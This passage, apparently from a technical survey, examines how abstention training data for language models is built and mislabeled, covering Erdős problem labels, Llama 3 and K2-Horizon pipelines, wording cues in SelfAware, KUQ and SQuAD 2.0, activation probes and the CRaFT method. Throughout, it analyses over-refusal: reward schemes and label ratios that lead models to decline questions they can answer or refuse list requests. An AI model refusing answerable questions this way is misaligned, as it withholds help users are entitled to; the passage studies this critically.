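| No solution passed Aletheia's own check | 488 |
| Solution fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Solution correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 |
| Solution correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Solution correct and apparently new | 5 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of them, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed. Another is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematics olympiad team. Three of the five new solutions settle only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the five substantial enough for a research paper. These results are weak evidence about the hundreds of problems on which Aletheia failed, some of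 which are famously hard.

The number of new solutions is uncertain. It had been as high as nine but fell as the team searched more of the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, published several months later, reports four new solutions and nine old ones. Feng and colleagues found it harder to establish whether a solution already existed than to check whether it was correct.

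For someone building a dataset, the most important result may be that Aletheia solved the wrong version of 50 of the 700 problems. Some statements contained copying errors or omissions, a few of them Erdős's own. Others used technical terms with more than one meaning, and Aletheia hadn't been given the definitions on Bloom's site. A developer who copied the statements without those definitions could end up with a question that has a fairly easy answer, although the problem Erdős meant was open. By comparison, only eight problems turned out to have published solutions. Both figures are minimums, because they cover only the problems for which Aletheia found a correct solution.

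Problem statuses on the site had been changing before AI systems became involved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some of the solutions were years old. Mistakes continued after the October announcement. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution that he and a friend believed was the first by a language model to an unsolved Erdős problem. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

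AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 and many mathematicians had worked on. Early in 2026, Feng and colleagues counted 1,179 problems on the site, 483 of them solved. In August, Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved and 652 open. The list had grown between the two counts, and some of the changes may record old proofs, so the difference between the solved totals isn't the number of problems solved in those months.

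### Choosing 68 problems out of 652

One way to avoid obscure problems with easy answers is to keep only those that experts consider important. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, does this for a test of AI systems. From the 652 problems that were open in August 2026, Bloom picked 65, which the test divides into 68 conjectures. He chose problems that seemed difficult and interesting, and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He had previously criticised using the whole list to measure AI progress, because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and how much people have worked on them.

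This improves the labels, because a forgotten solution is much less likely if dozens of specialists have worked on a problem for decades. But it adds a second selection to the first. The original list already leaned towards the subjects Erdős liked, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that their choice also leans heavily towards Bloom's favourites. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Where a problem was vague enough to allow several versions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one.

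A model trained to abstain on these 68 conjectures would learn from celebrated open problems but no obscure ones, so it might answer confidently when asked about a minor unsolved problem. It could also abstain too often on questions about Sidon sets, on which mathematicians have proved many results, unless the known questions in its training data included some of those results.

Even these labels went out of date almost immediately. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets. One of the five, the first problem on Bloom's site, dates from 1931, and Erdős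 called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported all five results on the day it introduced the benchmark. A dataset that copied the list that day and marked everything unsolved would have had five wrong labels out of 68, or 7%.

### Questions written from stored documents

Archives of open problems are small, but archives of documents can supply millions of questions along with their answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used documents this way to train its Llama 3 models. Llama 3 generated a factual question about a snippet of its own pretraining data and answered it several times. It also rated how informative its answers were. If they were consistently informative and incorrect, Llama 3 generated a refusal, which became the training target.

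This is similar to scoring a model on a quiz bank, except that the model writes the questions, which has the advantage that they needn't be about subjects that quiz setters like. But the questions still come from the pretraining data, so subjects that appear in many documents will be the subject of many questions unless the developer corrects for this. The questions also skew towards facts that a snippet states plainly and that Llama 3 tends to pick.

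Every refusal in this part of the training data concerns a fact that was in Llama 3's pretraining data but that the model failed to reproduce. The method can't supply examples about events after the pretraining data ends or about documents the model never saw. It also leaves out questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, or answered mostly in vague terms, because the method produces refusals only when the answers are consistently informative and incorrect. Llama 3 may still have learned to abstain on such questions from the clearer cases.

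*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on a family of six open models, describes a more elaborate procedure than Llama 3's. The main difference is that the label depends on the kind of fact rather than on whether the model gets it wrong.

The developers collect passages from openly licensed public sources, with a target number for each subject area. The passages are web pages, sections of regulations, or database records turned into readable text. The developers record each passage's source address and the date it was copied. A language model writes six questions and short answers from each passage, with a supporting quotation. Filters reject questions that give away the answer, depend on unstated context or mention "the passage". The model can rewrite a rejected question up to twice. A further check confirms that the passage supports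 the answer, and the developers remove near-duplicates.

At this point every question has an answer. A language model then reviews each question and changes its target to "[IDK]", meaning "I don't know", if the answer depends on a particular source or moment. The report's examples include a product's calories and current statistics given without a date. Questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. The original answers to the relabelled questions stay in the records.

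Suppose one passage gives the birth year of the minor composer from the first section, and another gives the calories in a breakfast cereal. The composer question keeps its answer because a birth year is fixed, even if hardly any model knows it. The answer to the cereal question is replaced with "[IDK]" because the recipe may vary by country or change next year, even if the cereal is so famous that most models know the usual figure. The label therefore reflects a judgement about whether the question has one stable answer. Many questions like the cereal one are underspecified, as the term is used here, and the most helpful reply would often be to ask which product or date the user means.

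The procedure makes certain kinds of unknown question much more common than in ordinary use. Product records, recalls, regulations and undated statistics are easy to collect through public databases and are also the kinds of information the reviewer relabels. Historical facts with a year in the question will nearly always be labeled known. A model could learn to answer when a question contains a date and abstain when it names a product.

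The target for each subject area doesn't prevent this. If the passages on food come mostly from product databases and the passages on history from encyclopedias, the two subjects will have very different shares of "[IDK]" labels, as astronomy and law did in the earlier example.

### How K2-Horizon trains on these questions

Before training, a model answers each question four times with a prompt that lets it abstain. The developers keep fully correct answers and abstentions, and discard wrong or partly correct answers. This avoids training on false statements, but it also increases the share of abstentions. Suppose that on some kind of answerable question the model is right 30% of the time, wrong 50% of the time and abstains 20% of the time. After the wrong answers are discarded, abstentions make up 40% of the remaining replies.

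Those abstentions reflect the knowledge of whichever model wrote the replies. For supervised fine-tuning, the developers mainly used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, from two other companies. If those models also wrote the abstention replies, K2-Horizon would learn to abstain partly based on gaps in their knowledge, much as Llama did when Cheng and colleagues trained it on other models' labels.

The developers also used reinforcement learning to train the largest K2-Horizon model to abstain. They used 15,000 prompts, half for following instructions and half for recalling facts or abstaining. The second half was split evenly between questions to answer and questions to decline. Its questions came from the pipeline and from an NVIDIA dataset on health, law and software engineering. On a question with an answer, the model received 1 point for a correct answer, 0.25 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong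 answer. On an "[IDK]" question, it received 1 point for abstaining and 0 for any answer.

These rewards can make the model decline questions that it knows the answer to. Let $q$ be the share of questions of some recognisable kind that have an "[IDK]" label, and let $p$ be the model's chance of being right when the question does have an answer. Answering earns $(1-q)p$ on average, and abstaining earns $q + 0.25(1-q)$. Answering is therefore better only when

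$$p > 0.25 + \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a kind of question never has an "[IDK]" label, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 25%. At $q$ = 20%, this threshold rises to 50%. Once $q$ passes 43%, abstaining is better even at 100% confidence, because any answer to an "[IDK]" question scores nothing.

The even split makes that threshold easier to reach. If only 10% of users' questions called for abstention, as in the earlier example of balancing, a kind of question that called for abstention 10% of the time in actual use would do so 50% of the time in training. The model should answer such questions when it is more than 36% sure, but the training would reward it for never answering them.

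*K2-Horizon* reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that allows abstention. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 23.5% of the questions right and scored 15.1 for avoiding hallucinations. The version trained on instructions and abstention scored 23.8% and 20.8 on the same two measures. The developers then merged it with four versions trained on other skills, such as searching and using tools, and the combined model scored 24.5% and 34.9.

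The accuracy figures are reassuring, since a model that had started refusing many questions it could answer would probably get fewer right. But the larger improvement in avoiding hallucinations came with the merger, so the abstention questions can't explain all of it. The test also isn't entirely independent of the training data, because the developers used its abstention prompt to generate training replies. These scores also can't show whether the model learned to decline questions about products in particular.

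### When an unsolved label expires

An "unsolved" label goes out of date when someone solves the problem, as apparently happened with the Navier–Stokes problem. It can also become incorrect when someone finds an old proof or an editor corrects the problem statement.

An "unsolved" label becomes wrong once the problem is solved. According to Quanta Magazine, most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas of mathematics. Unsolved labels in those areas will therefore probably become wrong sooner than labels in, say, archaeology. The rate at which known questions are marked unknown, $\alpha$, grows over time and grows faster in some subjects than in others, and this kind of error can put questions in the wrong order.

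Some unanswered questions become answerable at a predictable time. For example, the question of who will win an election can be answered once the votes are counted. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses Known-Unknown Questions, a dataset that includes questions about future events as well as unsolved problems.

Recording a date with each label would help, but the developer also needs to know when the model's training data ended. The unit distance conjecture was open until May 2026. For a model whose data ended in January, "I don't know" remains a reasonable reply, but "nobody knows" became false in May. A model whose data ended in August may have read the disproof and be able to describe it. The same question can therefore need a different label for each model, like the questions in a quiz bank. (For answers that changed after a model's data ended, the testing rule in *AbstentionBench*,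 as *DeclineCraft* (2026) summarises it, is that the model should acknowledge the cutoff.)

Adamczewski and Bloom plan to use dates this way for testing. They can remove any conjecture that was settled before a model's training data ended and compare all the models on the rest. Nie and colleagues also check whether their questions have received accepted answers, and may replace solved ones with others from a pool of more than 7,000 candidates.

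Deleting solved questions would be wasteful for abstention training. A solved Erdős problem closely resembles an open one in subject and style, so it could be a valuable known question if the model can give the answer. Without such examples, the model may learn to treat anything that sounds like an Erdős problem as unknown. Repeated deletion also changes the mix of unsolved questions that remain, because the easy ones and those that attract attention disappear first.

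K2-Horizon's developers keep records that allow a similar repair. Each passage has a date and the original answer is still available, so a program could turn a question about the current unemployment rate into one about the rate in a particular month, and restore the answer. The developers would then have to test whether the model can answer the new question correctly.

Rechecking is more reliable for finding answers than for confirming that there are none, because a published proof can show that an "unanswered" label is wrong, while a failed search leaves the label almost as doubtful as before. People also tend to recheck the questions that interest them. The Erdős problems received far more scrutiny after October 2025, but an unanswered post about an old programming library may keep its label for years after the answer appears somewhere else. A developer can reduce this bias by rechecking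 a random sample of questions from every subject.

Verifying labels does not change which questions the archive contains. Nie and colleagues' dataset has 395 questions on science and 16 on culture and recreation, and those counts would stay the same even if they verified every label.

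## Tests of whether the wording gives the label away

Even if every label in a dataset is correct, the wording of the questions can give the labels away. Suppose most unsolved questions begin with "Will" or "Why", and most questions with known answers ask for a name or a date. A model can then fit its training data by abstaining whenever a question begins with "Will" or "Why", and it may later decline to answer "Why is the sky blue?"

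Developers can check for this problem by training a simple classifier on the words of the questions alone. If a classifier trained on part of the dataset can predict the labels of the remaining questions, the words must carry information about the label, because a classifier this simple has no knowledge of history or physics. A language model trained on the same questions could also rely on the wording instead of learning the limits of its knowledge.

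### Classifiers that count words

The usual choice is a TF-IDF classifier (short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency"), which turns each question into a list of numbers, one for each word. In a common version, a word that appears $c$ times in the question gets the weight

$$c \times \log\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions in the dataset and $n$ is the number that contain the word. If 900 of 1,000 questions contain "the" and 50 contain "will", a single "the" has a weight of 0.1 and a single "will" has a weight of 3.0. Logistic regression then learns how strongly each word counts towards an unknown label. Most information about word order is lost, although some versions also count pairs of adjacent words.

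*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares a word-count classifier with a method that uses a model's activations. For detecting toxic language, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, not far below the activation method's 0.93 and 0.95 with two models. For telling positive from negative sentiment, which depends more on how words combine, the classifier scored 0.83 and the activation method scored 0.97. The same comparison is useful for abstention, because a probe with a high AUROC may only be detecting the wording of the questions.

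### SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions

SelfAware mixes questions that supposedly nobody can answer with ordinary factual ones. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts, who could use search engines, judged each question independently, and the researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. Examples include "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" and whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea. In a sample of 100, a quarter were questions on which scientists disagree, and half were philosophical or a matter of personal preference.

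The 2,337 answerable questions come from TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Yin and colleagues used SimCSE, a program that compares the meanings of sentences, to choose the answerable questions closest to the unanswerable ones. This should make the topics more alike, but it doesn't remove the quiz style from the wording of quiz questions.

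When Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from SelfAware, it got only 43% of the answerable ones right. GPT-4 had therefore probably not learned the answers to many of SelfAware's "answerable" questions, though Yin and colleagues think it plausible that models have, since the answers are in Wikipedia.

Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ), from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023), has a similar design but is about twice as large. Crowd workers received a category of unknown question with examples, then wrote a new question and explained why nobody could answer it. Three workers then voted on the category. This produced 3,437 questions, of which 437 were about unsolved problems. The others were about the future, personal opinions and hypothetical histories, or had false assumptions or missing details. Typical examples are "What will be the top performing stock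 in 10 years?" and "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?"

Amayuelas and colleagues took their 3,447 known questions from the same three banks as SelfAware, and also used SimCSE to match them. So in both datasets, different groups of people wrote the known and unknown questions, for different purposes.

### How SQuAD 2.0 disguises its unanswerable questions

SQuAD 2.0 is designed to avoid such obvious differences. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 unsupported questions to the original SQuAD. For each paragraph of a Wikipedia article, they asked crowd workers to write up to five questions that the paragraph couldn't answer. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The workers also saw the existing SQuAD questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

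One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker wrote the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't give the name, but a careless reader might answer with the eagle act. About half of the wrong answers that people and models gave to unanswerable questions were exactly these plausible answers.

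Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the new questions. Workers had made 21 unanswerable by changing a name, number or date, 20 by using an antonym, and 9 by adding or removing a negative. Seven were actually answerable. One in three training questions is unanswerable (43,498 of 130,319), compared with about half in the development and test sets. A model that learned the training ratio would therefore abstain too rarely on the test set, and Rajpurkar and colleagues adjusted each model's cutoff for abstaining on the development set.

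Some wording still gives the label away. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, as are 89% of those containing "never". Sen and Saffari think this explains how a model trained on the dataset handled questions they had negated, such as "Who wasn't the Norse leader".

### Predicting the label from the question

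Asai and Choi, whose audit of "no answer" labels appears in an earlier section, also measured how well the question alone predicts whether annotators found an answer. They used BERT, an early language model, instead of word counts. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, and the last column shows results for a system that also reads the document.

| Dataset | Baseline | Question only | Question and document |
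|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

The question-only classifier beat the baseline by 12 to 14 percentage points on every dataset. On Natural Questions and TyDi QA, that is more than half the improvement of a system that had the document. On SQuAD 2.0, it is less than a third, so Rajpurkar and colleagues' instructions to their workers seem to have helped. BERT had already learned from Wikipedia before this training, so its success is less clear evidence of a wording cue than a word counter's would be.

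Some of these cues are also good reasons to abstain. Asai and Choi looked at 50 Natural Questions examples that both the question-only classifier and a full system had classified correctly. About a third were vague or weren't questions at all. Others contained phrases such as "which of the following" without the options, so no document could answer them. But the classifier also recognised requests such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Annotators often marked these unanswerable only because the answer had to come from a single paragraph, and a chatbot that learned this cue would refuse to make lists.

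Question-only tests miss cues that depend on both the question and the passage, such as how many words they share. Sen and Saffari trained models on five datasets and found that fewer of the models recognised an unanswerable question when it shared many words with its passage. The models seemed to treat shared words as a sign that the passage held the answer.

Sen and Saffari also tested their SQuAD 2.0 model with the question removed entirely. It still scored 49.5, or 65% of its usual score, but half of the questions in that test set are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have scored about 50.

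### Six datasets and six models

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues ran the most thorough test of wording cues in abstention data in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026). They trained probes on six datasets to find out whether a model represents different kinds of unanswerable question in similar ways. SUM and UMWP contain maths problems with missing information, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain questions whose passage may lack the answer, and SelfAware and KUQ contain questions that nobody can answer. The researchers left out KUQ questions that were ambiguous or rested on false assumptions.

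They took 600 questions from each dataset (568 from SUM), half of them answerable, and ran them through six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. On held-out questions from their training dataset, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. On SelfAware, their AUROC was about 0.995.

A TF-IDF classifier, which uses no language model, had an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. When Kamiński and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it still scored between 0.89 and 0.91.

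### Why agreement between SelfAware and KUQ proves little

Researchers often take success on a second dataset as evidence that a model has learned something general. Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on KUQ and tested them on SelfAware, which they describe as outside the training distribution. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cutoff where a model mistakes known questions for unknown ones as often as the reverse. Fine-tuning lowered this rate from 42% to 23% for the 13-billion-parameter chat model, and they conclude that training on KUQ improves the general ability to separate known from unknown questions.

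The word counter's results undermine that conclusion. If its scores for each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an equal error rate of about 18%, below Llama's 23%. The comparison is rough because Amayuelas and colleagues used different samples and judged Llama by whether its replies expressed uncertainty. Still, a program that only counts words can pass the same test, so passing doesn't show that a model can recognize which questions it can't answer.

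SelfAware and KUQ give similar results because they were built the same way. Both take their known questions from the same three question banks and their unknown questions from people who were deliberately asking a different kind of question. As Kamiński and colleagues point out, KUQ therefore repeats SelfAware's flaw, so it can't serve as a check on SelfAware.

A model could also separate the two halves perfectly and still fail to detect when it lacks an ordinary fact. If a user asked for the birth year of the minor composer from the first section, the question would look like those in the known half, so the model would guess.

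Researchers still use both datasets. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* tests ten recent models on KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only how often models refuse to answer SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question that didn't resemble a quiz question would score well.

### What minimal pairs change

A minimal pair is two nearly identical examples, one answerable and one not. In SUM, each pair is a maths problem and a lightly edited version that can't be solved. In the MuSiQue pairs, both examples have the same question, but in one, a similar paragraph without the answer replaces one of the paragraphs needed to answer it.

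The word counter did poorly on these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.48 on MuSiQue and 0.24 on SUM, which is worse than guessing. The SUM score was probably so low because pairs were often split between the training and test data. The word counter would then have seen almost the same words with the opposite label, and so confidently given the wrong one. The probes beat it by at least 44 points on each of the maths and passage datasets, so they must have used something other than word frequencies there.

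The word counter also did poorly on SQuAD 2.0 and UMWP, which Kamiński and colleagues don't describe as minimal pairs. But it had only 600 examples from each, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found that a word counter for toxic language improved from 0.84 with 500 labels to 0.90 with about 5,000. A cue such as "never" may be too rare to learn from a few hundred questions, but a model trained on all 130,000 could still learn it.

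Other researchers have also started pairing answerable and unanswerable examples, for similar reasons. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) objects that the unanswerable questions in SelfAware and SQuAD 2.0 were written independently of any answerable counterpart. The paper makes a linguistics puzzle unsolvable by deleting one of its examples, so each pair differs only in that example. *Knowing the Store* (2026), on AI agents that look things up in a stored memory, found that classifiers based on word counts predicted its labels with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. To fix this, it keeps the question the same and changes what the memory contains.

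That remedy isn't available for unsolved questions, because a developer can't change what humanity knows and has to change the question instead. A developer could pair "How many planets are there in the universe?", an example from Amayuelas and colleagues, with the same question about the solar system. "Is there an odd perfect number?" could be paired with "Is there an even perfect number?", which is easy to answer because 6 is one. The edits also have to vary. If "universe" appeared only in the unknown questions, a classifier that counts words would learn to associate it with the unknown label.

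### What remains without the words

Kamiński and colleagues had no such pairs for SelfAware and KUQ, so they tried to remove the effect of wording statistically. They predicted each question's activations from its TF-IDF weights, subtracted the prediction, and trained a probe on what was left. On SelfAware, the probe's AUROC fell from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92. Probes also separated the questions that the word counter had misclassified, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

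So the activations contain something that word counts miss. It could be information about whether a question has an answer, or a difference in style, such as sentence structure. Kamiński and colleagues say that their method reduces the problem without removing it, and that settling it would require unknowable questions with matched wording.

The transfer results are more convincing for questions with missing information. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models for probes trained on one dataset and tested on another. Each row with a double arrow covers both directions.

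| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SUM ↔ UMWP | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 ↔ MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths ↔ SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths ↔ MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware → SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The probes transferred within maths and within passages in every model. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain this, since word counts fail to predict the label on SUM and MuSiQue. Transfer between maths and passages depended heavily on the model and on the layer where the probe read the activations. With a different choice of layer, scores for transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94.

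The last row suggests that models represent "nobody knows" differently from "information is missing", but this finding is fragile. After the researchers subtracted the effect of wording, SelfAware probes scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on SUM in three of the six models. The original probes may have transferred badly because they had learned to recognise question style, which doesn't help on maths problems.

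The researchers also compared the directions in which activations differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. In the raw activations, the direction for unknowable questions was distinct from the other two in all six models. When the researchers rescaled the activations to allow for how they normally vary together, the separation wasn't reliable in any model. They conclude that it is still unresolved whether models represent the two conditions separately.

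### Probes in conversations and as gates

Kamiński and colleagues also built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time, with a label at each turn for whether the model had enough information yet. Probes trained on single questions did badly on these conversations, with AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested. New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, partly because later turns are more likely to be answerable. When the researchers compared only conversations at the same turn, the new probes still averaged about 0.80, so the activations did contain information about the label, but a word counter applied to the user's messages did about as well, at 0.79.

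In the last set of experiments, the researchers used a probe to decide whether the model should answer. For each kind of question, they used a probe trained on the other kinds. Across four models, the share of questions handled correctly, with either a right answer or a proper refusal, rose from 32–43% to 52–61%. They got a higher share, 58–66%, by simply telling the model in the prompt to abstain when it should.

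The probe's errors came largely from using the same cutoff for every source. In the two models that the researchers examined more closely, it blocked at least 94% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within most datasets, though, it still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance, so a separate cutoff for each source could reduce the errors.

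In the conversations, the probe decided when the model should ask for more detail. This improved the final results for two of the four models but made them worse for Qwen3.5-9B. Better detection would have added little, since a version that used the true labels succeeded at most 8 percentage points more often. The models often failed to make good use of the user's reply.

### A cue in the data may go unused

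None of these word-only results shows that a particular language model relies on the wording. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) makes this point about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time on a standard dataset, so a model could do fairly well without reading the first.

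To test whether a model trained on both sentences relied on the second alone, Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a cruder classifier had got right and edited the first sentence so that the correct label changed. For example, they moved a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made it true that she was riding in a desert. A model that used only the second sentence would have kept its old answer. On the edited examples from that dataset, the model gave the new correct label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible changes of label. For the sixth, from "neither" to "follows", it did so only 42% of the time, contrary to the researchers' claim that the figure was consistently above 70%.

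Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on SQuAD 2.0 in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took questions that a model had answered and swapped the passage for a random one. The models changed their answer to "no answer" 97.6% to 99.5% of the time, so their answers clearly depended on the passage. On MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, models changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time. How much a model relies on cues in the wording therefore has to be measured for each dataset.

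This test leaves out the most important cases for abstention because it includes only questions that the model answered at first. A model could decline every question containing "never" without reading the passage, and its score would not change. A random passage is also easy to reject because it shares so few words with the question, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

SelfAware and KUQ have no passages to swap, so the equivalent test would change the style of the question. A developer could write unsolved questions in the style of a quiz and factual ones in the style of Quora, then check whether the model's refusals depend on the style or on whether the answer is known. If the model declined to say why the sky is blue but named the discoverer of an odd perfect number, though none has ever been found, it would have learned to refuse based on style.

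Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their probes, which show only what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it to decide when to abstain. They had planned to alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changed, but they didn't run that experiment. Itai and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, described in the first section, but only on one small model, Qwen3-4B.

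## Experiments that change the training questions

Tests of wording show only what a model could learn from a dataset. To find out what it does learn, researchers train the same model on different versions of the data and compare the results.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

Models trained to abstain on quiz questions labeled by whether their own answers were correct often decline questions they could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to two kinds of conflict in the labels.

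In a static conflict, two questions with similar activations have opposite labels. For example, a model might correctly name the capital of one small island state (a known question) but not that of its neighbour (an unknown question). Because the activations are similar, training the model to decline the unknown question also makes it more likely to decline the known one. Zhu and colleagues compared each unknown question with the known question whose activations were most similar. Many of these pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the activations point in exactly the same direction.

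Such pairs aren't necessarily mistakes. If the model can't tell two questions apart, mixed labels correctly show that it gets questions like these right only some of the time.

A dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, while the labels still describe the model as it was before. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly, which they call rehearsal training, and then tested it again. The model had initially given the right option a probability below 50% on 5,175 MMLU exam questions, and that probability rose on 69% of them. On TriviaQA, the success rate rose on only 12% of the questions that had started below 50%.

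These figures count even a rise from 10% to 12%, so they don't show that the model had learned the answers. On the MMLU questions that started at 50% or above, the probability rose only 13% of the time. The same pattern would appear if the rehearsal had simply made the model's probabilities less extreme.

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, selects training questions by the model's correctness, its certainty, and how it changes during the rehearsal. Certainty means how strongly the model favours one option on a multiple-choice question, or how similar its ten replies are on an open question. CRaFT keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain. It discards unknown questions on which the model improved during the rehearsal, and keeps the unknown questions on which the model is least certain. Questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer are therefore among the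 first discarded, although confident mistakes are arguably what abstention training most needs to correct.

The published algorithm also discards unknown questions whose success rate stayed the same. On TriviaQA, that would remove every question the model missed in all ten attempts, because its success rate couldn't fall further. A figure caption in the paper describes a different rule, which removes only those whose success rate rose.

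The table gives results for the Llama 3 model, as percentages of all test questions.

| Training questions chosen by | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU declined | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| Correctness and certainty | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 |
| Correctness and change | 62.1 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 43.0 | 11.2 | 45.8 |
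| All three (CRaFT) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but on MMLU the model trained with it declined more than twice as many questions as the one whose training questions were selected by correctness alone, and it answered fewer correctly. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT produced fewer correct answers in seven of the eight comparisons.

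It did better on Zhu and colleagues' own score. If the original model got a share $c_0$ right and $w_0$ wrong, and the trained model gets $c$ right and $w$ wrong, the score is

$$c - w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0}$$

The original Llama 3 model got about two thirds of the MMLU questions right, so the score deducts about 2 points for each wrong answer. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, that penalty suits a model that answers only when it is at least 67% sure. CRaFT scores 34.0, compared with 20.4 for correctness alone. Its extra refusals were also somewhat selective. The correctness-only model was right on 75% of the questions it answered, so declining another 22.6% of the test at random would have lowered its share of right answers by about 17 percentage points. CRaFT's share was only 10.6 points lower. CRaFT therefore gave a better trade-off for a cautious product, but this does not show that it reduced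 over-refusal.

The ablations, which leave out one part of the method at a time, don't show a consistent benefit from either part. On TriviaQA, selecting by certainty reduced refusals from 41.4% to 32.9% and raised the share of right answers. But the share of wrong answers rose more, and the score fell from 18.8 to 12.8. This contradicts the paper's claim that selecting by certainty alone improved the score on both kinds of task. With an older Llama 2 model on MMLU, selecting by certainty without the rehearsal filter scored slightly higher than the full method.

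The ratio of unknown to known questions, rather than conflict between labels, may explain much of the over-refusal. All these training sets had four unknown questions for every known one, although the Llama 3 model had originally answered two thirds of the test questions correctly. By the class-ratio formula, this multiplies the odds that a question is unknown by about 8, which is enough to cause heavy over-refusal even without conflict. Because the ratio was fixed, Zhu and colleagues could compare ways of choosing questions, but they couldn't measure how much of the over-refusal came from conflict. The sets may also have differed in size. If "unknown" meant a probability below 50%, the rehearsal filter left at most 1,604 unknown MMLU questions, while a set of 5,000 at that ratio needs 4,000.

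### Removing or down-weighting borderline questions

An and colleagues also remove ambiguous questions, but they use a probe to find them. They train the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and apply it to the rest of the training set. The distance of a question's activations $\mathbf{x}$ from the probe's boundary is

$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

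They keep the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary and label each one by the side it falls on. The label therefore comes from the probe's prediction instead of the model's reply to that question.

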